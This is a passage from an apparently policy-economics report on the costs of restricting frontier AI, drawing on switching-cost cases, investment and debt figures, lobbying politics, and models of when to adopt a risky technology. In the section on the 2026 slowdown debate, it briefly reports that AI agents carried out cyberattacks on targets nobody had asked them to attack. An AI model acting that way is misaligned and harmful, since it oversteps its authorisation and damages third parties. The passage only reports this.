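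His model gives each company a score and makes the odds of choosing it proportional to *e* raised to that score. For an office whose newest computer was three years old, his estimates imply that having a rival's system multiplied the odds of choosing that rival again by about ten, and that having an IBM 360 or 370 multiplied the odds of choosing IBM by about nine. But if the office had only older IBM machines, its odds of choosing IBM were slightly lower than if it had no IBM system. These figures leave out the smaller effects of the office's past spending and computing capacity.

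The amount an office had invested in its supplier made little difference. Greenstein suggests this could be because most switching costs, such as learning a new operating system, are one-off and don't grow with each extra machine. He does not call his results a direct measure of lock-in, because an office may return to a supplier simply out of satisfaction. In a later article, *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (1995), Greenstein notes that no careful research had tested the common belief that switching was prohibitively expensive.

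### Programs that outlived their machines

Offices eventually scrapped those mainframes, but many kept the programs. Programmers had written a large share of business software in COBOL, a language from 1959, and IBM made sure its later mainframes could still run it. In 2017, Reuters estimated that 43% of banking systems used COBOL. In April 2020, when the pandemic overwhelmed New Jersey's unemployment office, the governor appealed for volunteers who knew the language.

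Banks and agencies that still use COBOL mostly keep it because their old programs are hard to replace. A program that has calculated pensions for 50 years contains thousands of rules that programmers added as laws changed, often without writing down why. Most of those programmers have retired. Anyone replacing the program has to work out what it does in every unusual case, and a mistake could mean that pensioners receive the wrong amount.

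Banks that do switch systems tend to take longer and spend more than they planned. In 2008, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia expected to replace its core banking software in four years for A$580 million. The work took five years and cost more than A$1 billion, though the bank also expanded the project. The British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over a weekend in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million of them couldn't get into their accounts, some for weeks, and the failure cost the bank about £330 million that year.

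The US tax authority struggled even longer to replace its main file of individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s. It began trying around 2000 and still hadn't finished in 2024. Because the old system kept working, Americans could go on filing their taxes and the authority could put up with so many delays.

### The removal of Huawei equipment

Governments ordered phone companies to stop using Huawei's equipment because they feared China could use it for spying or sabotage. Huawei's low prices had attracted many small rural carriers in the United States. Its equipment was hard to remove piece by piece. Early 5G networks ran on top of 4G equipment, and the two usually had to come from the same maker, so a company that removed Huawei's 5G radios often had to replace its 4G radios too.

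In September 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added up carriers' estimates and found that replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE would cost $1.84 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. By July 2022, the FCC put the reasonable cost of the claims it had approved at $4.98 billion, 2.7 times the first estimate. The two totals don't cover exactly the same carriers, because Congress had opened the programme to larger ones, but the budget was far too small.

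At first, the FCC could pay only about 40% of each claim. Some carriers couldn't afford to finish the work, and the FCC repeatedly gave them more time. Congress provided the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, four years after the original funding. In the meantime, equipment the government considered a national security threat stayed in use.

In July 2020, the British government banned phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. It expected these rules and its earlier limits on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. Days before the announcement, BT's technology chief had told MPs that removing Huawei equipment within three years would cause blackouts for mobile customers. He asked for at least five years and ideally seven.

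BT had estimated that an earlier, milder rule would cost it £500 million, and said it could meet the stricter one for about the same amount. The long deadline probably made this possible, because BT could replace much of the equipment when it was due for an upgrade anyway.

Even so, some of the work ran late. The government extended the deadline for removing Huawei from the network core, which directs calls and data, from January to December 2023. BT missed the new deadline too, though it had moved nearly all of its core traffic off Huawei equipment by then. In the Pentagon's replacement of Claude, most users likewise moved on time, but a few difficult systems remained.

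### Do forecasts of regulatory cost run too high?

Regulators usually estimate a rule's cost before they adopt it, and economists have sometimes checked those estimates afterward. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecasts overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

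But the forecasts were often right about the cost of each unit of improvement, and for ordinary rules they were about as likely to be too low as too high. The forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules led to less change than regulators expected. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter, but only 60 do. The total cost is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the regulator predicted the filter's price correctly. The air is also dirtier than the regulator promised. Similarly, Italy's ban on ChatGPT did little economic damage partly because some people got around it.

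Regulators overestimated unit costs more consistently for rules that used economic incentives, such as pollution permits that companies could trade. These rules let each company find its cheapest way to comply, and some companies found methods regulators hadn't thought of.

Later reviews are more cautious. In 2005, the US Office of Management and Budget looked at 47 rules and found that agencies were more likely to overestimate benefits than costs. Simpson (2014), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, judged the evidence too thin for a firm conclusion, because researchers had studied few rules and hadn't chosen them at random.

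By contrast, the Huawei and COBOL projects both cost more than planned. Such overruns are common in computing. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, examined 1,471 information technology projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. For about one project in six, the average overrun was 200%.

These findings are easier to reconcile if one separates the cost of replacing a technology from the cost of being without it. Project managers tend to underestimate the cost of replacement because they discover much of the work only after they start. People who warn of economic collapse tend to overestimate the cost of being without the technology because they assume that nobody will find a replacement. If the bank that expected to spend $300,000 on switching AI suppliers went over budget by the same proportion as the American Huawei programme, it would spend about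 $810,000, which would be annoying but wouldn't stop it from lending.

Warnings about the economic damage from restrictions are sometimes right. In 2021, Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser almost overnight, although farmers had far too little organic fertiliser to replace it. Rice production fell by about a fifth within six months, and the government began to lift the ban before the end of the year. Sri Lanka's farmers had neither another supplier nor enough time to adapt. Germany had other suppliers, and Britain's phone companies had both other suppliers and enough time.

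### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI chips have much shorter lives than power plants. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, while a coal plant can run for 40, so restricting AI gradually would waste less equipment. Withdrawing a single model would waste hardly any, because the same chips can run another. Data-centre buildings last longer, as do the gas plants that some companies are building to power them, so their owners would lose heavily in a general shutdown.

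The survival of COBOL is a reason not to rely too much on the short life of chips. Software and habits can outlast many generations of hardware, and firms are now using AI to write programs that their own staff may never have fully understood. Such a firm could reach the position of the pension office in much less than 50 years. But a good coding model can explain an old program and help to rewrite it, making this kind of lock-in easier to escape. That help would still be available under a freeze or if one model were withdrawn, but not if the government shut down every model capable of the work.

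Switching suppliers is easier with AI than in any of the earlier cases. A bank that changes models doesn't need to build a pipeline or replace equipment on phone masts. Most models take instructions in ordinary language, so switching to a rival's model is more like upgrading to a compatible IBM computer than buying one that can't run the old programs. The bank still has to test its prompts and get approvals again, but easier switching makes it much cheaper to withdraw one company's model.

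The advantage largely disappears if a government restricts every leading company at once, because customers would have no other supplier to turn to, as Germany had in Norway. Even if the government withdrew only one model, rivals might lack spare capacity, much as Germany lacked terminals to import liquefied natural gas. Higher prices would then reduce demand, as they did when some German factories cut back on making ammonia. In a general shutdown, nobody could buy access at any price, so a hospital with an urgent need would lose its model along with an advertising agency that could easily manage without one.

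AI users also have a fallback that gas customers lacked, because last year's model still works. For most office tasks, losing the newest model is therefore more like keeping an old mainframe for longer than like losing fuel in winter. But while a bank can keep running a COBOL program on its own computer, most firms reach AI models over the internet, and a developer can retire an old model at any time. A government that wanted firms to rely on older models would need developers to keep them available.

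Britain could let Huawei's equipment run for another seven years because the harm it feared was mostly in the future, and that time did much to keep costs down. A government would have less time to act against an AI model that was already doing harm, so the earlier cases may understate the cost of restricting AI.

Firms have also adopted AI much faster than they adopted coal, gas or mainframes. For now, this makes AI easier to give up, because many of the people who did the work without it five years ago are still employed, while few German factory managers could remember running a plant before gas. But it also worsens Collingridge's dilemma, because firms could become deeply dependent within a few years. Britain's plan to remove Huawei equipment spans more than seven years from announcement to final deadline, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

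## Investment, lobbying and the politics of restriction

The British government ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment even though BT had warned of blackouts, so the risk of serious disruption doesn't always prevent a restriction. Who would be harmed and how much influence they have also matter. With frontier AI, many of the people with the most to lose are investors. They have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so they could lose a lot of money in a freeze even if users kept every model they already had.

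### Who is paying for the data centres

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, more than two and a half times the $280 billion that Barrero and colleagues estimated US firms would spend on AI in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the companies also sell to consumers and foreign firms and use some of the equipment for other work, but they are clearly building for much larger sales than they have now.

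Profits no longer cover the companies' capital spending. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds Oracle to the group and finds that the five companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

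Lenders are supplying much of the difference. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report, which examined this borrowing. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. This debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023.

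Seven large technology companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt. Some are data-centre leases that haven't started, and some are contracts to pay for capacity whether or not the company uses it. Others guarantee a building's future value. Suppose a developer borrows to build a data centre, and a technology company guarantees that it will be worth at least $6 billion when the lease ends. If a freeze has reduced demand for training by then and the building is worth only $4 billion, the technology company owes $2 billion. The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, not an estimate of their losses, because they would get the use of buildings and chips for much of it.

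Life insurers and bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers such as utilities. A bank that relies on the same few AI suppliers as its rivals may therefore also have lent to those suppliers.

### AI's share of growth and of the stock market

Estimates of how much this spending adds to US growth vary widely, mainly because much of the equipment is imported. If a company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate US output, so output doesn't change. Without that subtraction, technology investment accounted for about half of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Knightley, an economist at the bank ING.

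Estimates that allow for imports are lower. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) note that the national accounts have no separate line for AI. They estimate that AI spending contributed about a third of the first quarter's 2.1% annualised growth, or 0.73 percentage points (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Growth rose to 3.4% in the third quarter, by the first official estimate (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). But in that quarter, imports of computers and chips roughly cancelled out investment in computers and software, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

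If a freeze led companies to order fewer chips, much of the lost production would be in Asia. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take only about 0.1% off US growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

Falling share prices could do more harm. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta made up 30.8% of the S&P 500, the main US share index, on 2 November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026). Many pension funds track the index, so a lot of people own AI shares without having chosen to. People also spend more when their shares rise. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that this effect was adding about 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2026. If the index fell 20%, he expects the effect to subtract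 the same amount instead, a swing of one percentage point that he would call a sharp slowdown but not a recession.

### How a freeze can hurt investors when users lose nothing

A share's price depends on the profits that investors expect over many years. For a company whose profit grows steadily, the standard formula is:

Value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here *r* is the annual return that investors require and *g* is the growth rate they expect. Suppose an AI company will make $10 billion next year, investors require 10%, and they expect profit to grow by 6% a year. The company is worth 10/0.04, or $250 billion. If a freeze leads them to expect growth of only 4%, it is worth 10/0.06, or about $167 billion. Its value has fallen by a third, although it has the same models, customers and profit as before.

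The company's value falls much less if investors believe the freeze will end. If profit stays at $10 billion for two extra years and then grows by 6% a year again, the company is worth about $224 billion, 10% less than before. But a government that froze development until somebody could show that stronger models were safe might not be able to promise an end date.

Debt magnifies these losses. A developer that borrowed 90% of the cost of a data centre loses its entire stake if the building's value falls by 10%.

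In November 2026, investors reacted sharply to the prospect of limits on data-centre construction, a much milder measure than a freeze. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and some of the winning candidates had promised to slow or halt construction. Two days later, the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 5.56% in its worst day in 19 months, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). HeadTopics' *US tech stocks plunge as midterm wins for AI critics spark sell-off* puts the loss across the US market at more than $3.2 trillion. At that point, nobody had lost access to a model and the new Congress had not met. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

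The election doesn't explain the whole fall. Technology shares had been sliding for a month, interest rates had risen, and the chip company Qualcomm had just reported weak sales. The S&P 500 fell by 4.4% that day. By Brown's figures, a lasting fall of that size would take about 0.2 percentage points off growth, but prices recovered a little the next day.

Some investors would lose much more than others. AMD's shares fell 15% and Nvidia's fell 9%, while Amazon's fell only 2.5%. The big cloud companies had escaped the previous day's selling because investors hoped slower construction would limit their spending, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026). A chip maker loses orders when construction slows, but a company spending heavily to compete may welcome a rule that also slows its rivals. PYMNTS describes a November survey in which just 16%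 of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending.

### Are AI companies too big to fail?

A bank is called "too big to fail" when its collapse would ruin so many others that the government has to rescue it. AI companies might reach a similar position if governments declined to restrict them, or bailed them out, for fear of what a crash would do to savings and lending. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) says the Federal Reserve's report found that the largest companies might absorb the losses in a downturn, but might also be much more exposed than their balance sheets suggest.

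A company can also be too important to fail because others need its services. *Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes that regulators identify such technology companies the way they identify important banks, by their size, their links to other firms and how easily customers could replace them. Its example is Zoom, which had only about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, when many schools and offices could hardly have worked without it.

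These two dangers need not occur together. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes how AI shares might collapse from overinvestment alone, without any restriction. In the milder version, technology companies and their shareholders take most of the losses, as in the dot-com crash of 2000. In the worse version, lenders lose so much that they cut off credit to other industries, as they did in 2008. Ramzanali argues that even then Congress should refuse to bail out AI companies or their financiers. Ramzanali wants Congress to protect workers, keep funding AI research that serves the public, and turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud computing service.

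That plan is possible because a data centre can keep operating after the company that built it goes bankrupt. A new owner can run the same models on the same chips as long as customers' fees cover the electricity and staff. People kept using the internet after the dot-com crash, even though the Nasdaq lost about 80% of its value after March 2000 and some 4,800 internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003.

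Users would still notice an AI crash. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, told CBS News that AI companies will have to raise prices if investors stop covering their costs. Developers short of money would also train fewer new models. For a bank that uses AI to check documents, a crash might therefore feel like a freeze on new models with higher prices, which would be unpleasant but much less serious than losing the service.

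The "too big to fail" argument is about people's reliance on AI spending and share prices, which can be high even if users could easily switch models. It gives governments a reason for caution, especially if banks hold more of the debt than is known. But it is weak evidence that restriction would stop the economy from functioning. It also applies most strongly to a freeze, the restriction that would disrupt users least.

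### How a growing industry gains political power

Callander (2025) describes regulation as a race in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Officials learn what harm a technology does mainly by watching people use it, so they have to let the industry grow before they know which rules to write. As the industry grows, it gains the power to block those rules. This adds a political cause to Collingridge's dilemma, because control could become difficult even if the technology remained easy to change.

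Callander starts from the assumption that politicians want votes. An industry can offer them votes in several ways:

- Numbers: how many voters work for the industry or its suppliers.
- Message: how much the public sympathises with it.
- Money: how much it can spend on campaigns and lobbying.
- Coverage: whether its supporters live in places that matter under the electoral rules.

A company's wealth does not automatically give it the other three. Callander also expects the first companies in a market to use their influence against later rivals by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. He offers a theory without measurements, but points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

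Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who want light AI regulation, raised $125 million in 2025, ahead of the 2026 elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta spent about $26 million on direct lobbying of the federal government in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

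The industry has done badly on the other three counts. In November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures about data centres went against them, according to HeadTopics. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new data centres, even though the state has a large share of those planned, which ought to give the industry local support. The result only partly reflects opinion about AI, since voters were also angry about the war in Iran and the price of fuel. Even so, AI companies' campaign spending did not get them a friendly Congress.

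The AI industry is politically weakest in its support among voters, which its customers could help to supply. Every electoral district has banks, hospitals and small businesses, and voters are likely to sympathise more with a hospital that is about to lose its software than with the owner of a data centre. If those customers came to depend deeply on frontier models, they would have a reason to lobby for them. The executives who protested against the suspension of Fable 5 gave an early sign of this.

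Callander suggests preventing this by giving an independent agency authority over AI early on, or by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. He warns that the industry might capture such an agency. He also thinks competition between AI companies could help officials by pushing the companies to reveal what they privately know about the technology when they lobby. Anthropic and Brockman support opposing political groups, which suggests the industry is already divided.

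### The slowdown debate of 2026

Leaders of AI companies sometimes ask for limits instead of using their power to resist them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, according to *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, an opinion column in The Irish Times.

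Amodei's two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, allowing the companies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments that each side could verify.

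On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

The column suggests that the companies may have self-interested reasons for such appeals, such as wanting relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cartel with regulators on its side, or a way to head off stricter rules. These motives fit Callander's theory, since a company near the front could gain from limits that held back its competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gives another reason to doubt the appeals. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months OpenAI was lobbying against a fairly modest California safety bill.

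But even if the motives are selfish, the proposals could still have value, because a limit that raised profits could also reduce the danger. The episode also shows that industry leaders and their investors may want different things. A slowdown might save OpenAI money but would reduce Nvidia's sales.

President Trump rejected the idea. According to the column, he stressed competition with China, and a headline alongside it quotes him calling attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy". The heads of several leading AI companies had publicly requested what he refused, so their lobbying does not explain his decision well. Economic dependence on AI is not a much better explanation, since fear of falling behind China would be just as strong if no American business used AI.

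Rivalry between the US and China is mainly an argument against either country slowing down alone. If both accepted the same limits and could check each other's compliance, neither would fall behind by obeying them. Two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to work towards a treaty on AI cooperation. The column's author supports a slowdown but expects little to happen, because companies won't restrain themselves and governments can use national security as an excuse not to act.

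### The reasons officials give

Officials have opposed, weakened or delayed restrictions on AI several times, and their stated reasons fall into different categories:

| Official or institution | Restriction | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matteo Salvini, 2023 | Italy's ban on ChatGPT | Companies and start-ups were using it | Dependence |
| Eight Democratic members of Congress, 2024 | California's safety bill, SB 1047 | Harm to the state's "innovation economy" | Competitiveness |
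| European Commission, 2025 | Duties on high-risk AI systems | Technical standards were not ready; firms needed simpler rules | Practical readiness and competitiveness |
| President Trump, 2026 | A slowdown in frontier AI | Competition with China | Rivalry |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the companies developing the most advanced models. The objection had to be about future innovation, because the bill would not have taken away any model that people were using.

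In Europe, officials began to treat strict digital rules as a disadvantage well before they delayed any part of the AI Act. By early 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, the European Commission had dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI and was under pressure to apply its existing rules more flexibly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

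The delay is weak evidence that the economic cost of restricting frontier AI has become too high for Europe. The EU did not postpone its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. It delayed duties that fall mainly on companies selling or using AI for particular tasks, many of which had not built the procedures to comply. The delay could still increase dependence later, because firms now have another 16 months or more to reorganise around systems that have not gone through the required checks.

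Salvini is the only person in the table who mentioned businesses already using AI, and he did so when Italian firms had barely begun to reorganise around ChatGPT. Politicians can therefore cite dependence that hardly exists. They may also hide real dependence behind talk of "competitiveness", which sounds better than admitting that a company in their district would struggle without its AI supplier. Four examples are too few to show how often either happens. But when Germany debated a gas embargo, its leaders spoke openly about factories and homes that needed the gas. American and European officials have mostly defended AI by citing the benefits they expect from it, which suggests that present dependence is not yet their main concern.

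### Pressure in the other direction

AI also creates opponents as it spreads. The 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI affect voters, as do rising electricity bills. In Callander's account, politicians represent people who care enough about an issue to change their vote, and until recently few people cared that much about AI. The November results suggest this is changing. Democrats in Congress have called for independent tests of AI systems and for protection from electricity costs linked to data centres.

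Much of this anger, though, is about the noise of data centres and the water and power they use. A ban on new data centres would make computing scarcer for every use, including medical research and document checking, and companies could still train a more dangerous model in the data centres they already have. They might also build new ones in states that welcome them. A freeze on more capable models would restrict that training but let existing data centres keep serving customers. Public pressure may therefore lead to a ban on new data centres, which would harm users more than a freeze would and do less to reduce the danger.

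Pressure for a freeze could grow quickly after an accident. The Irish Times column compares AI with medicines, which Britain began to regulate much more strictly after thalidomide, a drug given to pregnant women, caused severe birth defects. The drug industry was already established by then, and people already depended on its products.

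## Whether to restrict before adoption spreads

A government that waits for an accident before restricting AI may find that firms have already reorganised around the technology. A government that acts early knows less about the danger, which is the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, and may give up years of benefits to avoid a harm that never comes. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, at first to help governments decide whether to build on wild land.

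### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that cost-benefit analysis can be too favourable to irreversible projects. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. A planner who compares the average benefit of the road with the average benefit of the forest ignores the possibility that people may later learn what the forest is worth. The city can still build the road if it waits, but it can't restore the forest after cutting it down.

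Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value", often shortened to option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and more information will arrive.

Suppose adopting AI earns a country 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that AI will cause harm of 80 in the second. The country learns at the start of the second period whether AI will cause this harm, even if it has not adopted AI. If it has, it can then undo adoption at a cost of R.

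A country that adopts now earns 10 in the first period. In the second, it has an 80% chance of earning another 10 and a 20% chance of having to pay R, so adopting is worth 18 − 0.2R. If R is more than 70, the country is better off keeping AI and suffering the harm, because it loses 80 but still earns 10, a net loss of 70. Adopting is then worth 18 − 0.2 × 70, or 4. A country that waits earns nothing at first but has an 80% chance of earning 10 later, which is worth 8.

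| Cost of undoing adoption (R) | Adopt now | Wait, if the harm becomes known anyway | Wait, if only adoption reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| 30 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 70 or more | 4 | 8 | 0 |

Waiting is better once R exceeds 50, which is five times the benefit of adoption in one period. Permanent adoption brings benefits of 20 over two periods and an average harm of 16, for a net value of 4, while waiting is worth twice as much. A planner who looked only at averages would see that permanent adoption seems worthwhile but miss that waiting is better.

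The last column shows what happens if the country can learn about the harm only by adopting AI. If it waits, it learns nothing by the second period. Adopting then would earn 10 but cause average harm of 16, so the country never adopts and its payoff is zero. Adopting now is better at any R.

That result depends on the size of the harm. If the harm were 120 instead of 80 and adoption were irreversible, adopting now would be worth 20 − 24 = −4, so the country should stay out even though it would never learn whether it was right. Adoption breaks even at a harm of 100. People who expect AI to cause job losses and people who expect it to cause a catastrophe can therefore agree about how people learn and still disagree about what to do.

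Learning is also useless to a country that won't act on what it learns, as in the example when R is above 70. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms should adopt AI, cites a warning from earlier research that a delay counts as a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later. If AI companies can block any later restriction, the country is in the bottom row of the table even if its firms could switch away from AI cheaply.

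Option value can also be a reason to delay a restriction. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming. A freeze on new models would similarly give up growth that the economy might never regain. Whether that loss is harder to reverse than the harm from waiting depends on the restriction and the danger.

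There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, giving up the chance to spend a year learning more accounted for over 75% of what respondents would have paid.

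### The case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however few sectors have adopted the technology.

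A sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The new technology produces αN in the sector and would cause damage of δN after a disaster. The expected loss depends on the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), how soon it would arrive (λ) and the chance that the sector couldn't switch back (η). The bracket is the sum of the output the sector would lose by permanently giving up the old technology and the net damage from being stuck with the new one.

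If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The case for slow adoption therefore depends on lock-in as well as danger.

In their illustration, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formula implies that the following shares of sectors should have switched:

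| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

After the first couple of decades, the faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, partly because a more capable technology does more damage and partly because a few years' delay loses relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the damage would be larger than what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

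The long delays come partly from the assumption that a disaster would take 20 years to appear. If it took five years on average, the same formula would give full adoption after about 21 years at the lower growth rate. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuse, so the delays in the table are only illustrative.

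Firms adopt too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology could correct this if its rate varied by sector. A single rate would slow adoption in every sector but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. That order may be wrong, because the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-written disinformation, which could damage democracy while making money for social media companies.

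If governments can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the rest unrestricted. Under this rule, freight brokers might use a new model straight away while virus laboratories had to wait.

The model is less useful for judging a freeze because it assumes that the new technology keeps improving at the same rate no matter who uses it. It therefore supports limits on use but doesn't test limits on development.

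### When use is the way to learn

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". In his two-period model, people learn by using the technology. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so 30% adoption gives a 30% chance.

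Suppose again that AI earns 10 a period and has a 20% chance of being harmful, but now the harm of 80 can occur in both periods and adoption costs nothing to undo. A country that adopts AI everywhere in the first period loses 6 on average in that period, but learns for certain whether AI is harmful. It then keeps AI in the second period only if AI is safe, which is worth 8 on average. The total is 2, so the country should adopt even though it expects to lose in the first period.

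Gans compares how much AI a country should adopt in the first period with how much it should adopt if it could learn nothing. An optimist here would adopt AI even without the chance to learn, because its average benefit exceeds its average harm.

| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
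| In a laboratory, or as time passes | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; no change for pessimists |

Gans's case for speed is strongest in the top left of this table, while Acemoglu and Lensman's case is in the bottom right. They accept that early use might help people learn and leave that question to later research.

Economists had a similar dispute about land in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agreed with critics that the case for some development is stronger if only development can provide the missing information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is oil. But they thought people could often learn about environmental harm without development, since biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down. They also asked how much development people need in order to learn.

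Their second question matters a great deal in the two-period example. Suppose undoing adoption costs 70 or more, and a trial in 10% of the economy is enough to reveal the harm. The trial earns 1, adopting everywhere afterwards if AI is safe adds 8, and the 20% chance of being stuck with a harmful trial subtracts 1.4, for a total of 7.6. This is nearly twice the value of adopting everywhere at once.

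If a trial covering 10% of the economy has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, finding no harm is weak evidence of safety. The trial would have to cover about 43% of the economy before finding no harm justified wider adoption. The best first step would be to adopt AI in about 86% of the economy, which would be worth only 4.3.

In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. This advice is sensible only if small trials reveal a lot, but in his own model they reveal very little.

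### How people discover AI risks

Gans thinks laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions match those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. Tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show whether a chatbot answers exam questions, but not whether students will stop studying once everyone has one.

AI risks have been discovered both through testing and through use. Testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability on a simulated network, but the flaw that led to Italy's ban on ChatGPT appeared in a product that people were already using. Anthropic likewise didn't catch the researchers who hid their locations until after they had opened accounts. These cases can't show whether testing or use reveals more of the serious risks, but neither model's assumption fits all of them.

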